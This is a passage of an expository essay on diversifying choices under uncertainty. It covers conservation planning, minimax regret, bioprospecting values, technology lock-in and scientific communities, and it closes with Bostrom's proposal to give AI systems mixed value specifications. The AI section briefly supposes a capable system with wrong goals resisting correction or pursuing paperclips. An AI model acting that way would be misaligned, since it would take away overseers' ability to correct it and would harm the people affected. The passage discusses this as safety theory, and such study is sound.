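| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |

The third crop loses money but always gets a share. Few diseases have adapted to a rare crop, so a small amount of it is cheap insurance, and stored seed would serve the same purpose. In the Noah's Ark Problem, by contrast, the best plan leaves some species unprotected because each dollar spent on a species raises its survival probability by the same amount. Here, the first few stands do far more for a crop's survival than later ones.

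Weitzman concedes that the result may be too dramatic because his model leaves out every cause of death except disease. He also assumes that crops die independently, though he acknowledges that a disease that kills one strain is more likely to kill its close relatives. He expects correlations to complicate the formula without changing the overall picture. His advice to keep many kinds of crop does seem to hold, but a dozen close relatives of the main crop would offer little protection if the same disease could kill them all.

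### Species that help or harm each other

Species may also directly affect each other's chances of survival. Courtois and colleagues point out that Weitzman's ranking rule suits a zoo or gene bank better than a natural habitat, because it ignores these interactions. Their version of the rule also counts each species' effects on the others.

Let V be a species' distinctiveness plus its direct utility. Let r₂₁ be the change in species 2's survival probability for each one-point rise in species 1's, and let r₁₂ be the effect in the other direction. With two species, the score for species 1 becomes

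R₁ = (ΔP₁/C₁) × (V₁ + r₂₁V₂) / (1 − r₁₂r₂₁).

The denominator accounts for feedback, as when extra prey feed more predators, which then eat more prey. The formula for species 2's score is the same with the numbers swapped.

Suppose V is 12 for species 1 and 10 for species 2, and ΔP/C is 1 for both. The old rule ranks species 1 first, but the hypothetical effects below all reverse that order.

| Relationship | r₁₂ | r₂₁ | Score of species 1 | Score of species 2 |
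|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Species 1 eats species 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Each helps the other | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| They compete | −0.1 | −0.5 | 7.4 | 9.3 |

If species 1 is a predator, protecting its prey helps both, while protecting the predator harms the prey. If the two are a plant and its pollinator, the planner should favour whichever gives the other more help, unless the other is valuable enough to outweigh this. Between competitors, she has reason to favour the one that does less harm. When costs and improvements are equal, Courtois and colleagues show that the order reverses if

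1 < V₁/V₂ < (1 − r₂₁)/(1 − r₁₂).

For the predator and prey above, the upper limit is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, so the predator comes first only if it is worth more than 2.4 times as much as its prey.

Even when species interact in this way, the best plan is still extreme in Weitzman's sense. Shamir found that it need not be when one species needs another, but Courtois and colleagues assume that each extra point in one species' chance of survival has the same effect on the other. The new rule also needs many more numbers, since fifteen species have 210 possible effects on one another. Perry (2010), in *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem*, also tries to account for such relationships by measuring each species' ecological importance, so that Noah ends up with a working ecosystem.

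### Choosing without probabilities

Small errors in the survival probabilities can change the ranking. In the earlier example, the first wheat scored 0.36 and the rice 0.31, assuming that protection would raise the rice's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. If the true improvement were 12 points, the rice would come first.

Perry (2013), in *The precautionary principle, uncertainty and the Noah's Ark problem*, argues that climate change makes it very hard to know whether species will survive, what they will be worth, how they will interact and whether conservation projects will work. A planner who treats her guesses as known probabilities may take large risks without realising it. Perry recommends minimising the maximum regret instead.

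Regret, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) defines it, is how much worse an action turns out than the best action available in the same state of the world. The planner chooses the action c that minimises

max over states s of [(max over actions d of f(d, s)) − f(c, s)],

where f(c, s) is the payoff of action c in state s. This rule doesn't use probabilities.

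Suppose option A pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while option B pays 6 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. The planner can divide her money between them, and each pays in proportion to the share of her money she puts in it.

| Share on A | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

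She minimizes her maximum regret, at 3.75, by putting 62.5% of her money on A. More generally, if A can beat B by at most *a* and B can beat A by at most *b*, she should put *a*/(*a* + *b*) on A. Her maximum regret is then *ab*/(*a* + *b*), a formula that *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) derives. If she can't divide her money, she should choose A, which has a maximum regret of 6.

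A planner who maximises expected value would put everything on A if the probability of state 1 were above 37.5%, and everything on B if it were below. If both states were equally likely, putting everything on A would be worth 5 on average and the 62.5% split would be worth 4.25, so minimising maximum regret would yield 0.75 less on average.

The economist Charles Manski has applied this rule to medicine and public policy. His *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (2009) shows that, in a large class of problems, following the rule means giving different treatments to apparently identical people. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that giving everyone the same treatment risks one large mistake, while dividing people between two treatments guarantees a mistake but limits its size.

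Another cautious rule, maximin, maximizes the worst possible payoff. In the medical problems, both treatments might have their worst outcomes at once, so maximin gives everyone the treatment whose worst outcome is better. But A and B never fail in the same state, so maximin splits the money too. It puts only 37.5% on A, which yields a payoff of 3.75 in either state.

These results don't always favour keeping several options. Suppose the planner spins a wheel that has a 62.5% chance of landing on A, then gives all her money to whichever option it lands on. Her expected regret in each state is the same as if she had split the money, so the two plans are equally good by that measure. But the wheel leaves her with only one option, so she has to split the money if she wants to learn from both or have a spare in case one fails.

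### Regret depends on the list

Under minimax regret, an option the planner never uses can change how she splits her budget. Suppose someone proposes option C, which pays 9 in state 2 but loses 20 in state 1. She still puts nothing on C, but it raises the best possible payoff in state 2 from 6 to 9, so splitting between A and B leaves more regret in that state. To minimise her maximum regret, she has to cut A's share from 62.5% to about 44%. A rival could therefore change the budget by proposing a project that nobody intends to fund. Defenders of the rule can reply that a missed opportunity is a real loss, but it still seems odd that C should change the choice between A and B when it provides no new information about either.

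The result also depends on which states the planner lists. Suppose she adds a third state in which A yields nothing and B yields 20. A's share falls to one third, even if this state is extremely unlikely, because the rule ignores how likely each state is. To use the rule sensibly, she has to decide which states are too far-fetched to include. That requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which she was trying to avoid.

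She may also leave out states that matter. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* proposes that estimates from formal models are generally too optimistic, especially for poorly understood problems. If so, a maximum regret of 3.75 covers only the states somebody thought to include. Planners then have reason to trust estimates less in unfamiliar problems, but the proposal doesn't identify the missing states or show that two poorly understood options are safer than one well-understood option.

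Perry's argument also requires measuring payoffs on one scale, because regret is the difference between two payoffs. Yet he argues that goals such as the number of species and their ecological importance have no common unit, and that fundamental uncertainty about how species interact makes it impossible to express ecological value in money. He recommends aiming for the resilience of ecosystems, which would provide a single goal, but someone who prefers another goal can apply the same rule to it and fund different species.

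When planners know very little about any of their options, they might divide the money evenly. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, who found that an even split comes close to maximising the worst-case expected value when uncertainty about the right model is high and similar for every option. Doing nothing counts as one option and gets only an equal share, so great uncertainty isn't a reason to do nothing. But the result doesn't apply when planners understand one option much better than the rest.

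### Does diversification require risk aversion?

Perry and Shankar (2017), in *The State-contingent Approach to the Noah's Ark Problem*, plan separately for each possible state of the world. Their planner, Noah, prepares for bad states in advance instead of relieving the damage afterwards, and he favours species that support whole ecosystems. Unlike minimax regret, this approach uses probabilities, although they are the planner's own judgements.

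In a later talk, *Conservation decision-making under uncertainty and the state-contingent approach*, Perry and Shankar (2019) compare several methods on a hypothetical plan to save the orange-bellied parrot. Minimising the maximum loss puts all the money into one action and maximising expected utility puts it all into another, while their state-contingent approach funds every action. Each action's share depends on the probability of each state, society's attitude to risk and how well the action works in each state. *Allocating conservation resources between uncertain future states of nature* (2025) develops this example and discusses how the approach could apply to the Tasmanian devil.

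The other methods don't always concentrate money this way. In the example of A and B, minimax regret and maximin both split the money, and expected utility can too. Suppose both states are equally likely and the planner's utility is the square root of her payoff, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. She should then put 62.5% on A, the same share that minimax regret recommends. The two rules agree here only because the odds are even. If state 1 had a probability of 75%, she would put about 94% on A, but the minimax-regret share would stay the same.

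That planner splits her money because she is risk-averse. In *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) say a person prefers diversification if, whenever she thinks several options equally good, she thinks any mixture of them at least as good as each one alone. This is equivalent to risk aversion under expected utility, but not in other theories of choice. In those theories, a person who always prefers less spread in her payoffs for the same average may still not want to mix options she considers equally good.

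A planner who maximises expected utility will strictly prefer a split only if she is risk-averse, provided that each option pays in proportion to its share and splitting doesn't teach her anything or change the odds. The split's expected payoff is then the weighted average of the options' expected payoffs, which can't exceed the best of them.

Without those conditions, even a planner who is indifferent to risk may diversify. If one cure is enough, she has reason to fund a second independent treatment. If planting more of a crop makes it more vulnerable, she should plant others as well. She may also learn by trying several options. Manski recommends "adaptive diversification", which means using several policies at once and changing their shares as the planner learns how well they work.

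A planner may also care about how regret is distributed across people. Suppose half of a group of patients would gain 10 more from treatment A than from B, the other half would gain 6 more from B, and doctors can't tell them apart. Giving everyone A maximises the average benefit, but leaves half of them 6 worse off than they would be with B. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers a planner who minimises the average squared regret, which penalises large losses more than proportionally. She would give A to 10²/(10² + 6²), or about 74%, of the patients.

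None of these motives gives her a reason to split between options just because they have different names. If A yielded 10 and B yielded 6 in one state, and both yielded nothing in the other, B would never do better than A, so both a risk-averse planner and one who minimises regret would allocate everything to A.

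## How many alternatives are worth paying for, and who will pay?

A planner who needs only one cure has reason to fund a second independent treatment. The same reasoning applies to a third and a fourth, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose every candidate succeeds with probability p, one success is worth R, and further successes are worth nothing. The nth candidate matters only if the first n − 1 all fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(n−1), and it then has to succeed itself. Its value is therefore

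p(1 − p)^(n−1)R.

The planner should keep adding candidates as long as this value is at least the cost of one more. In the table below, a success is worth 1,000 and each candidate costs 1 to keep.

| Chance that each candidate succeeds | Value of the first candidate | Number worth keeping | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 366 | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 230 | 90% |
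| 10% | 100 | 44 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 9 | 99.8% |

Once candidates are good enough that many are worth keeping, improving them further reduces the number she needs. If each has a 10% chance of working, the first 43 have only about a 1% chance of all failing, so the 44th is worth 1.08 and the 45th less than 1. The 44th is as likely to work as the first, but she is much less likely to need it. If each has a 1% chance, the first 43 all fail 65% of the time, and the 44th is still worth about 6.5. Candidates exposed to a common shock, like seed collections in one building, become redundant even sooner.

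A planner who doesn't know p should average the value of each candidate across the probabilities she thinks possible, rather than average the probabilities themselves. If she thinks that 1% and 10% are equally likely, using their average of 5.5% in the formula gives 71 candidates, while averaging each candidate's value gives 161. The extra candidates waste a little money if the true figure is 10%, but they are worth having if it is 1%.

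In the formula, she pays for every candidate, whether or not she uses it. If she can test candidates one at a time and stop at the first success, she pays for a test only when she reaches it. A candidate is then worth testing when its turn comes if the test has a positive expected return, meaning that pR is more than the cost of the test. A candidate queued behind N others still adds very little if she will probably never reach it.

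### Species as drug leads

Economists have argued about this last point in connection with bioprospecting, the search for useful chemicals in wild organisms. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a 1997 article from the American research institute Resources for the Future, notes that nearly 25% of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients from plants. Conservationists therefore hoped that drug companies would pay to protect forests.

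Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper bound on what one more species would be worth to a company and found that it was modest. If each test costs c and N other species are available, the extra species is worth

(pR − c)(1 − p)^N

to a single search. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the numbers that Simpson and his colleagues used. A new drug is worth $450 million, a test costs $3,600, there are 250,000 plant species, and each has a 12 in a million chance of providing the drug. The expected return on a test is $5,400 − $3,600 = $1,800, but the company reaches the last species only about 5% of the time, so the species is worth about $90.

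Assuming 10.52 searches a year forever and a 10% discount rate, the total is about $9,400 per species. In western Ecuador, which had the highest density of unique plants in the study, one more hectare of habitat would save about 0.0022 of a species. That hectare is therefore worth $21 to drug companies, far less than a farmer could make from it.

A different success rate would lower the estimate, because Simpson and his colleagues chose the one that makes the last species most valuable. At 8 in a million, a test would barely cover its cost. At 100 in a million, some other species would almost certainly provide the drug first, and the last one would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar to each search. Resources for the Future illustrates this redundancy with caffeine, which occurs in both tea and coffee. The two plants are genetically distinct, but somebody looking for caffeine needs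 only one of them.

In *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, Simpson and Sedjo (1996) compare the result to the puzzle of why water costs less than diamonds. Water is indispensable, but it is so abundant that one more litre is worth little. Similarly, wild species as a whole may be irreplaceable as a source of medicines even if companies would pay almost nothing for one more species.

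### Do better clues make leads more valuable?

Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, replied that nobody searches by testing large numbers of things in random order. Oil companies pay more for land near known oil fields, and drug companies also have clues about which species are promising. Many plants have evolved chemical defences because they can't run away from predators, and frogs, which lack a hard shell, secrete toxins. A search of the venom of only 70 snake species led to an anticoagulant that reached human trials. The US National Park Service was granting about 25 permits a year to collect samples in Yellowstone, whose hot springs have unusually diverse bacteria. Companies also gave up shares of their profits for access to remote places, which would make little sense if every place were equally promising.

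To see why clues matter, suppose a company has an unlimited supply of ordinary leads that each have a 1% chance of success and cost 1 to test. On average, it needs 100 tests to make a discovery. If it learns of one lead with a 10% chance and tests that first, it needs an average of 1 + (0.9 × 100) = 91 tests. The promising lead is therefore worth 9, even though the company would eventually have made the discovery without it. Rausser and Small call this value an "information rent", to distinguish it from the value a lead has because leads are scarce.

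In this example, as long as the search is worth doing, what the company would pay for the lead depends on the cost of testing but not on the size of the prize. If each test cost only 0.5, the lead would save only 4.5. Cheaper laboratory work can therefore reduce what companies will pay to preserve a promising forest.

Rausser and Small then simulated searches across the same eighteen biodiversity hotspots. They treated each 1,000-hectare plot as a lead and judged how promising it was by its density of unique plant species. The highest value, for land in western Ecuador, was $9,177 per hectare. They said this figure illustrated how large the values could be and was not an estimate of what the land was worth.

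Costello and Ward tested the explanation by keeping Rausser and Small's numbers and changing only the order of the search. In random order, a hectare in western Ecuador was worth $8,836. When they searched the least promising land first, it was still worth $8,455. They traced the rest of the gap between $21 and $9,177 to other differences between the two studies.

| Difference | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on value per hectare |
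|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species in the search | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| Share of species lost when 1% of habitat disappears | About 0.25% | 1% | × 4 |
| Searches per year | 10.52 | 26.43 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing one species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |
| Discounting (a small coding error) | 10 | 11 | × 1.1 |
| Leads differ in quality | No | Yes | × 1.2 |
| Most promising leads come first | No | Yes | × 1.04 |

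The biggest factor in the table is redundancy. Simpson and his colleagues counted every plant species in the world as a possible substitute, which left a 5% chance that all the others would fail. Rausser and Small counted only species in the hotspots, which raised that chance to about 62%. Their theory attributes most of a lead's value to saved search costs when leads are so abundant that a search nearly always succeeds. But in their simulation most searches failed, and about 93% of a hectare's value came from improving the chance of success.

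Neither study had defended its numbers in detail, so Costello and Ward collected ranges from published research and from laboratories. Giving equal weight to values across each range, they put the average value of the most biodiverse land at $1.23 per hectare. The most favourable combination of numbers gave $300. When they assumed that some species were more promising than others and that companies searched those first, the average rose to $14. Rausser and Small were therefore right that promising leads can be worth much more than ordinary ones, but these averages still seem too small to stop many people from clearing land.

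If extinction left only 62,500 plant species, Costello and Ward's average would rise from $1.23 to $700 per hectare, because each remaining species would have fewer substitutes. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to pay for conservation only after most plant species were extinct.

### Private value and social value

These estimates measure what a drug company would pay. A drug is usually worth more to society than to its maker, because many patients would pay more than the price and the company doesn't receive the difference. Simpson and Sedjo acknowledge this, and Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, criticise most existing estimates for not measuring full social welfare.

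If a drug were worth ten times as much to society as to the company, the calculation that gave $21 for western Ecuador would give nearly $600. The increase is more than tenfold because the cost of testing stays the same. A government might therefore have good reason to protect land that no company would pay for. But redundancy limits the social value too, because patients don't benefit from a second source of a drug they already have. If the success rate were 100 in a million, the last species would be worth almost nothing as a drug lead even if the drug were worth ten times as much.

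Governments could also try to make companies value species more by subsidising their laboratories, so that the companies could test the last species sooner. Simpson and Sedjo doubt that this would help conservation much. If companies expected to make a lot of money from the last species, they would already have bought the equipment to test it quickly. If they didn't, faster tests would add little to its already very small value. They conclude that anyone who wants to protect a habitat should look for more effective means, such as paying for its conservation directly.

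Competition between companies may raise private payments. Rausser and Small point out that each company considers whether a new lead duplicates its own leads, but not a competitor's. Companies may also buy leads to keep them away from competitors. Some of that money could pay for conservation, but competition would also encourage several companies to search for the same discovery when one would be enough.

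### The advantages of concentrating

Many technologies improve as more people use them, but so far we have assumed that a candidate's quality doesn't depend on how many people use it. Manufacturers learn to make a technology more cheaply (economists call this "learning by doing"), engineers learn to repair it, and other companies build products that work with it. Economists say an option has "increasing returns" when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

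Suppose a technology's unit cost starts at 100 and falls by 20% each time total production doubles. After 1,024 units, or ten doublings, the cost is about 10.7. If the same production is split equally between two technologies, each doubles only nine times and its unit cost falls to 13.4. With four technologies, each reaches 16.8. A society that keeps four technologies in equal use therefore pays 56% more per unit than one that picks a single technology, before it spends anything on separate training or spare parts. If it already knows which technology is best, this is a strong argument for using only that one.

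Often nobody knows which alternative is best, and the choice depends on who happens to adopt first. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people choosing one at a time, in random order, between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive with every new user.

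For example, suppose each earlier user adds 1 to a technology's value. Apart from that, people who prefer A value it 8 more than B, and people who prefer B value it 2 more than A. Once A is three users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so everyone does from then on. Once B is nine users ahead, everyone chooses B. Until then, each new user is equally likely to prefer A or B, so A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one. The chance that A gets three ahead before B gets nine ahead is 9/(3 + 9), or 75%. A would be better for the group by an average of 3 per person, but there is a one in four chance that everyone ends up using B.

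On average, the contest is over after 27 people have chosen. Just after B wins, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next person who prefers A to choose A. If another hundred people adopt B first, the payment must exceed 101. Supporting the alternative is therefore cheapest at the beginning, when people also know least about which technology is better. One of Arthur's examples is the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the American industry after engineers had developed it for submarines. Some engineers believed that gas-cooled reactors would have been at least as good with the same amount of development, but nobody can be sure because those reactors never received it.

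A government can't necessarily solve this problem by taking charge. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) added uncertainty about how good each technology is. The central authority in its model is like a gambler with two slot machines whose odds she doesn't know, who can learn about one only by giving up a chance to play the other. Cowan found that even an authority that makes the best use of its information eventually settles on one technology, which may be the worse one. A few bad early results can make further trials of the better technology look like a waste of money, and without those trials the authority won't discover its mistake. It still has one advantage over individual adopters, because it can take into account what later users will learn from each trial.

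### Why innovators neglect alternatives

Arthur's adopters want something that works today. Inventors may also put too little work into alternatives, even though they can profit from a technology that becomes popular later. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why. If an inventor improves a technology before people want it, somebody else may improve it again before demand arrives. The later inventor then gets the profit, even though the later version builds on the earlier one.

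Suppose an inventor can improve the technology that everyone uses now, which would earn her 10 and be worth 15 to society. Or she can improve an alternative that nobody uses yet. When people switch to it, her improvement will be worth 30 to society, and she will receive all of that if hers is still the latest version. In any short period, let the chance of the switch be proportional to z and the chance of another improvement be proportional to m. The probability that the switch comes first is

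z/(z + m).

If the switch takes ten years on average and a new improvement takes two and a half, z is 0.1 and m is 0.4, so she has a 20% chance of profiting. If we ignore the delay, she expects 6 from the alternative and 10 from the current technology. She therefore works on the current technology, although society would gain twice as much from the alternative. If more inventors worked on the alternative, improvements would come faster and each inventor would be even less likely to be paid for hers.

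In Acemoglu's model, a planner who cared about everyone's benefits would choose a more diverse set of research projects, and the economy would grow faster. The argument depends on people eventually wanting the alternative. If the inventor's alternative had less than an even chance of ever being useful, its expected value to society would be below 15 and the current technology would be the better choice. The model therefore supports correcting an incentive that is too weak, but not funding every neglected idea.

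Differences among researchers provide what Acemoglu calls a "partial (imperfect) remedy". Some researchers work on an alternative because they find it more interesting, know more about it, or disagree with everyone else about its prospects. In the example, anyone who would give up more than 4 to work on the alternative will choose it. These researchers pay for society's diversity out of their own incomes. The remedy is partial because there may be too few of them, and they have no particular reason to be interested in the alternatives society will need. A funder can recruit more researchers by paying them the difference between 4 and what they would give up, which costs less for people who already nearly prefer the alternative.

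### Keeping rival hypotheses alive

Scientists share their results freely, so one group's misleading result can discourage everyone. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) discusses the history of stomach ulcer research. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients failed to find any, and most scientists lost interest. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause many ulcers. The 1954 study was reasonable evidence that happened to be misleading, and too many scientists acted on it at once.

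Zollman ran computer simulations of groups of scientists who chose between two methods. Each scientist used the method she currently thought was better, then revised her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she was connected to. Nobody tried the other method just to learn about it. Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only a few others were more likely to end up agreeing on the better method than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but they took longer.

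Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. Five teams each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a team abandons it if fewer than half of the patients it knows about recover. If the teams pool their results, there is about a 6% chance that they all give up. If each team sees only its own results, it has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five do is only about 1 in 8,000. At least one team will almost certainly keep using the new treatment, and it may persuade the others later.

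But until then, more scientists will be using the worse treatment. If the teams never communicate, those that gave up on the better treatment will never find out that they were wrong. The benefit comes from delaying agreement, not preventing it, which is why Zollman calls the useful kind of diversity "transient". He found that scientists who begin with strong opinions can have the same effect as limited communication, because they don't give up after one bad result. But if strong opinions are combined with limited communication, the group may go on disagreeing long after there is enough evidence to settle the question.

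*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, repeats this kind of simulation with a wider range of numbers. Limiting communication helped only in a narrow range of cases where the problem was especially hard, with few scientists, little data for each, and two methods that were almost equally good. In other cases, it mostly slowed the group down.

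The five-team example changes in the same way. With a hundred patients per team instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results lead everyone to abandon the better treatment falls from about 6% to less than 1 in 100,000, so keeping the teams apart gains almost nothing. A funder usually doesn't know in advance how much better one method is than the other, so she can't easily tell whether her field is one of the hard cases. She may do better to let everyone share results and pay one team to continue with the less popular method for a fixed period. That protects the method from being dropped after an early run of bad luck, without hiding evidence from anyone.

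## Should an AI system be given one set of values or several?

Developers who give a very capable AI system the wrong goals may be unable to undo the mistake, because the system could resist correction or use up resources that nobody can recover. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) explains why it is hard to give a system the right goals. Developers could easily program a goal such as calculating the digits of π, but a superintelligent system that pursued it probably wouldn't be safe. "Coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, might be a safe goal, but nobody knows how to program it.

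Bostrom suggests that developers who can't settle on one set of values for an AI system could combine the leading candidates. He calls this "utility diversification", after the utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is. His argument is purely theoretical and concerns systems that don't exist yet.

### The comparison with prior probabilities

A system that learns from evidence needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis about the world a starting probability. Suppose one prior gives a true hypothesis zero probability and another gives it 1%. A system with the first prior will never accept the hypothesis, because evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times anything is zero. An equal mixture of the two priors starts the hypothesis at 0.5%. Three independent observations, each ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, then raise it to 83%.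 The mixture gives some other true hypotheses a lower starting probability, but a superintelligent system could gather enough data to make up for that.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to goals. If a system controls vast resources and satisfying human values takes only a small part of them, giving those values some weight may matter more than giving no weight to anything else.

The comparison between mixing goals and mixing priors is imperfect because evidence gradually reduces the weight of bad hypotheses in a mixed prior, but nothing does this for bad goals in a mixed utility function. If half of the mixture is a mistake, the system could still be pursuing that mistake a million years later. The case for mixing goals therefore depends on how much people would lose if some resources went to mistaken goals.

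### When sharing resources pays

Suppose developers have two value specifications. Each has a 50% chance of being right, and resources that go to the wrong one produce nothing of value. Let s be the share of resources that goes to the right one.

| Value produced | Average value if one specification gets everything | Average value if each gets half |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √s | 0.50 | 0.71 |
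| 1 if s is at least 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| s² | 0.50 | 0.25 |

As with the planner who divided her money between two options, splitting gains nothing on average if value is proportional to resources. It helps if each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before, as under the square-root rule in the second row, and it helps even more if a tiny share is enough. But it hurts if value requires resources on a large scale, as in the last row.

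Bostrom's argument is strongest for resource-satiable values, which a small share of the available resources can almost fully satisfy. A system that controlled billions of galaxies could presumably keep everyone on Earth healthy and free with a very small fraction of them. Hedonistic utilitarianism isn't resource-satiable, because it counts one more happy mind as an equal gain whether ten or ten billion already exist.

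The benefit of including a second specification also depends on how likely it is to be right. Under the square-root rule, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities. If one specification has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, they should get 80% and 20% of the resources, which raises the average value from 0.60 to 0.67. If the alternative has only a 10% chance, including it raises the average to just 0.61. But if 1% of the resources is enough to satisfy either specification fully, including the 10% alternative raises the average to 0.70.

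Many people would divide resources in proportion to each specification's probability of being right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this Proportionality and say that philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. Proportionality can lower expected value when value is proportional to resources. If one specification has a 90% chance of being right and the other has a 10% chance, a 90:10 split has an expected value of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, compared with 0.90 for giving everything to the more probable one.

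### How to write the mixture

A utility function with two parts won't necessarily make a system divide its resources between both. Suppose developers tell a system to maximise the number of forests plus the number of libraries. If the cost of another forest or library stays the same however many already exist, the system will spend everything on whichever is cheaper. To make it provide both, the developers have to build an upper limit or diminishing returns into the function.

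Bostrom gives a formula for adding a bounded goal to one that may be unbounded. When the main goal's score, U₁, isn't negative, the total is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

U₂ is the score for the added goal and ranges from 0 to 1, γ sets that goal's importance, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the goal relevant if U₁ is zero. A slightly different formula covers negative values of U₁. Bostrom devised this to make a system willing to trade influence with hypothetical alien AIs, but he suggests that developers could use it for other mixtures of goals.

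For example, suppose developers try to program human values as U₁ but mistakenly make U₁ count paperclips. They also include a rough measure of human welfare as U₂, with γ = 0.1. Raising U₂ from 0 to 1 multiplies the total by 1.1, so the system would give up to 9% of its paperclips to do it. If people need only one galaxy in a hundred billion, they will get it. If the developers had added U₂ to U₁ instead, the system would have given up at most one paperclip.

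### Satisfying two values at once

The same resources can sometimes serve several values at once. In Bostrom's example, the value of the world is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Developers who pick one meaning at random have a 50% chance of filling the world with worthless objects. If they reward both walking and quacking, the system may invent something that does both fairly efficiently. If this produces 90% of the possible value under either meaning, the developers do better than the 50% they would average by picking one, even though value is proportional to resources.

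Bostrom notes that the result probably wouldn't include any actual ducks. He would prefer to define the goal as whatever "duck-like" really means and have the system work out what that is, a method he calls "indirect normativity". But this could be hard to program, so he treats the mixture as a fallback. Developers should first do their best to define what they value, and combine the leading candidates only if they still aren't confident in any single one.

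Some values don't combine well when each gets its own share of resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people at all. If she splits her money equally between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, their effects cancel out. By either view, buying bed nets to protect children from malaria would be better than this split, though not the best option. An AI system that gave equal budgets to two separate programs could waste its resources in the same way, whereas one that judged the combined result by both values could choose the bed nets.

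### What to leave out

Bostrom's proposal requires every added component to be at worst neutral. If that holds, he argues, developers risk losing at most a fraction of the value they could have had. If a component is harmful, the loss can be much larger. Suppose specifications A and B are equally likely to be right, value follows the square-root rule, and B does 1 unit of harm if it is wrong. An even split is now worth 0.71 − (0.5 × 1) = 0.21 on average, while A alone is worth 0.50.

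It is hard to tell whether a component is neutral, because that judgment requires a standard of value, and developers are mixing values because they are unsure which standard is right. A total utilitarian would think a component that prevents births does serious harm, while an anti-natalist would think the same of one that creates people. Developers can still exclude goals that nearly every plausible view condemns, such as cruelty. They also need to check how components behave together. An AI system that combines the seemingly harmless goal of keeping people alive with a badly specified goal might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

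Diluting resources among several sets of values may be a serious loss even if the mistaken ones are harmless. Losing half of the universe's resources to a harmless mistake would halve the value of the future if value is proportional to resources, but it would hardly matter if human values are satiable, meaning that limited resources can fully satisfy them. People who disagree about diversification may therefore be disagreeing about how much of what matters is satiable.

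### Weighted sums and the problem of scale

Philosophers have developed several rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and developers could in principle build these into an AI system. The most popular is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The chooser scores each action according to each theory, weights each score by her confidence in that theory, and adds up the results.

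This case adapts an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues. Ten giraffes are in mineshaft A, twenty canaries are in mineshaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it but drowns those in the other. Peter Singer's view gives the two species the same moral status, while Shelly Kagan's gives canaries a lower status than giraffes. Suppose that on Kagan's view a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

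| Action | Survivors | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 5 giraffes and 11 canaries | 16 | 7.75 |
| Partly block both | None | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks equally between the two shafts is the worst choice on both views. If the two views are equally likely to be right, blocking B has the highest weighted sum, an average of 12.5.

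But this assumes a giraffe's life is worth the same amount on both views. If a canary's life is worth the same on both instead, all of Kagan's scores quadruple, and blocking A comes first with an average of 25. If the best possible result counts as 1 on each view, blocking neither comes first. No observation of giraffes or canaries could show which scale is correct, so the developers would decide the outcome by choosing one.

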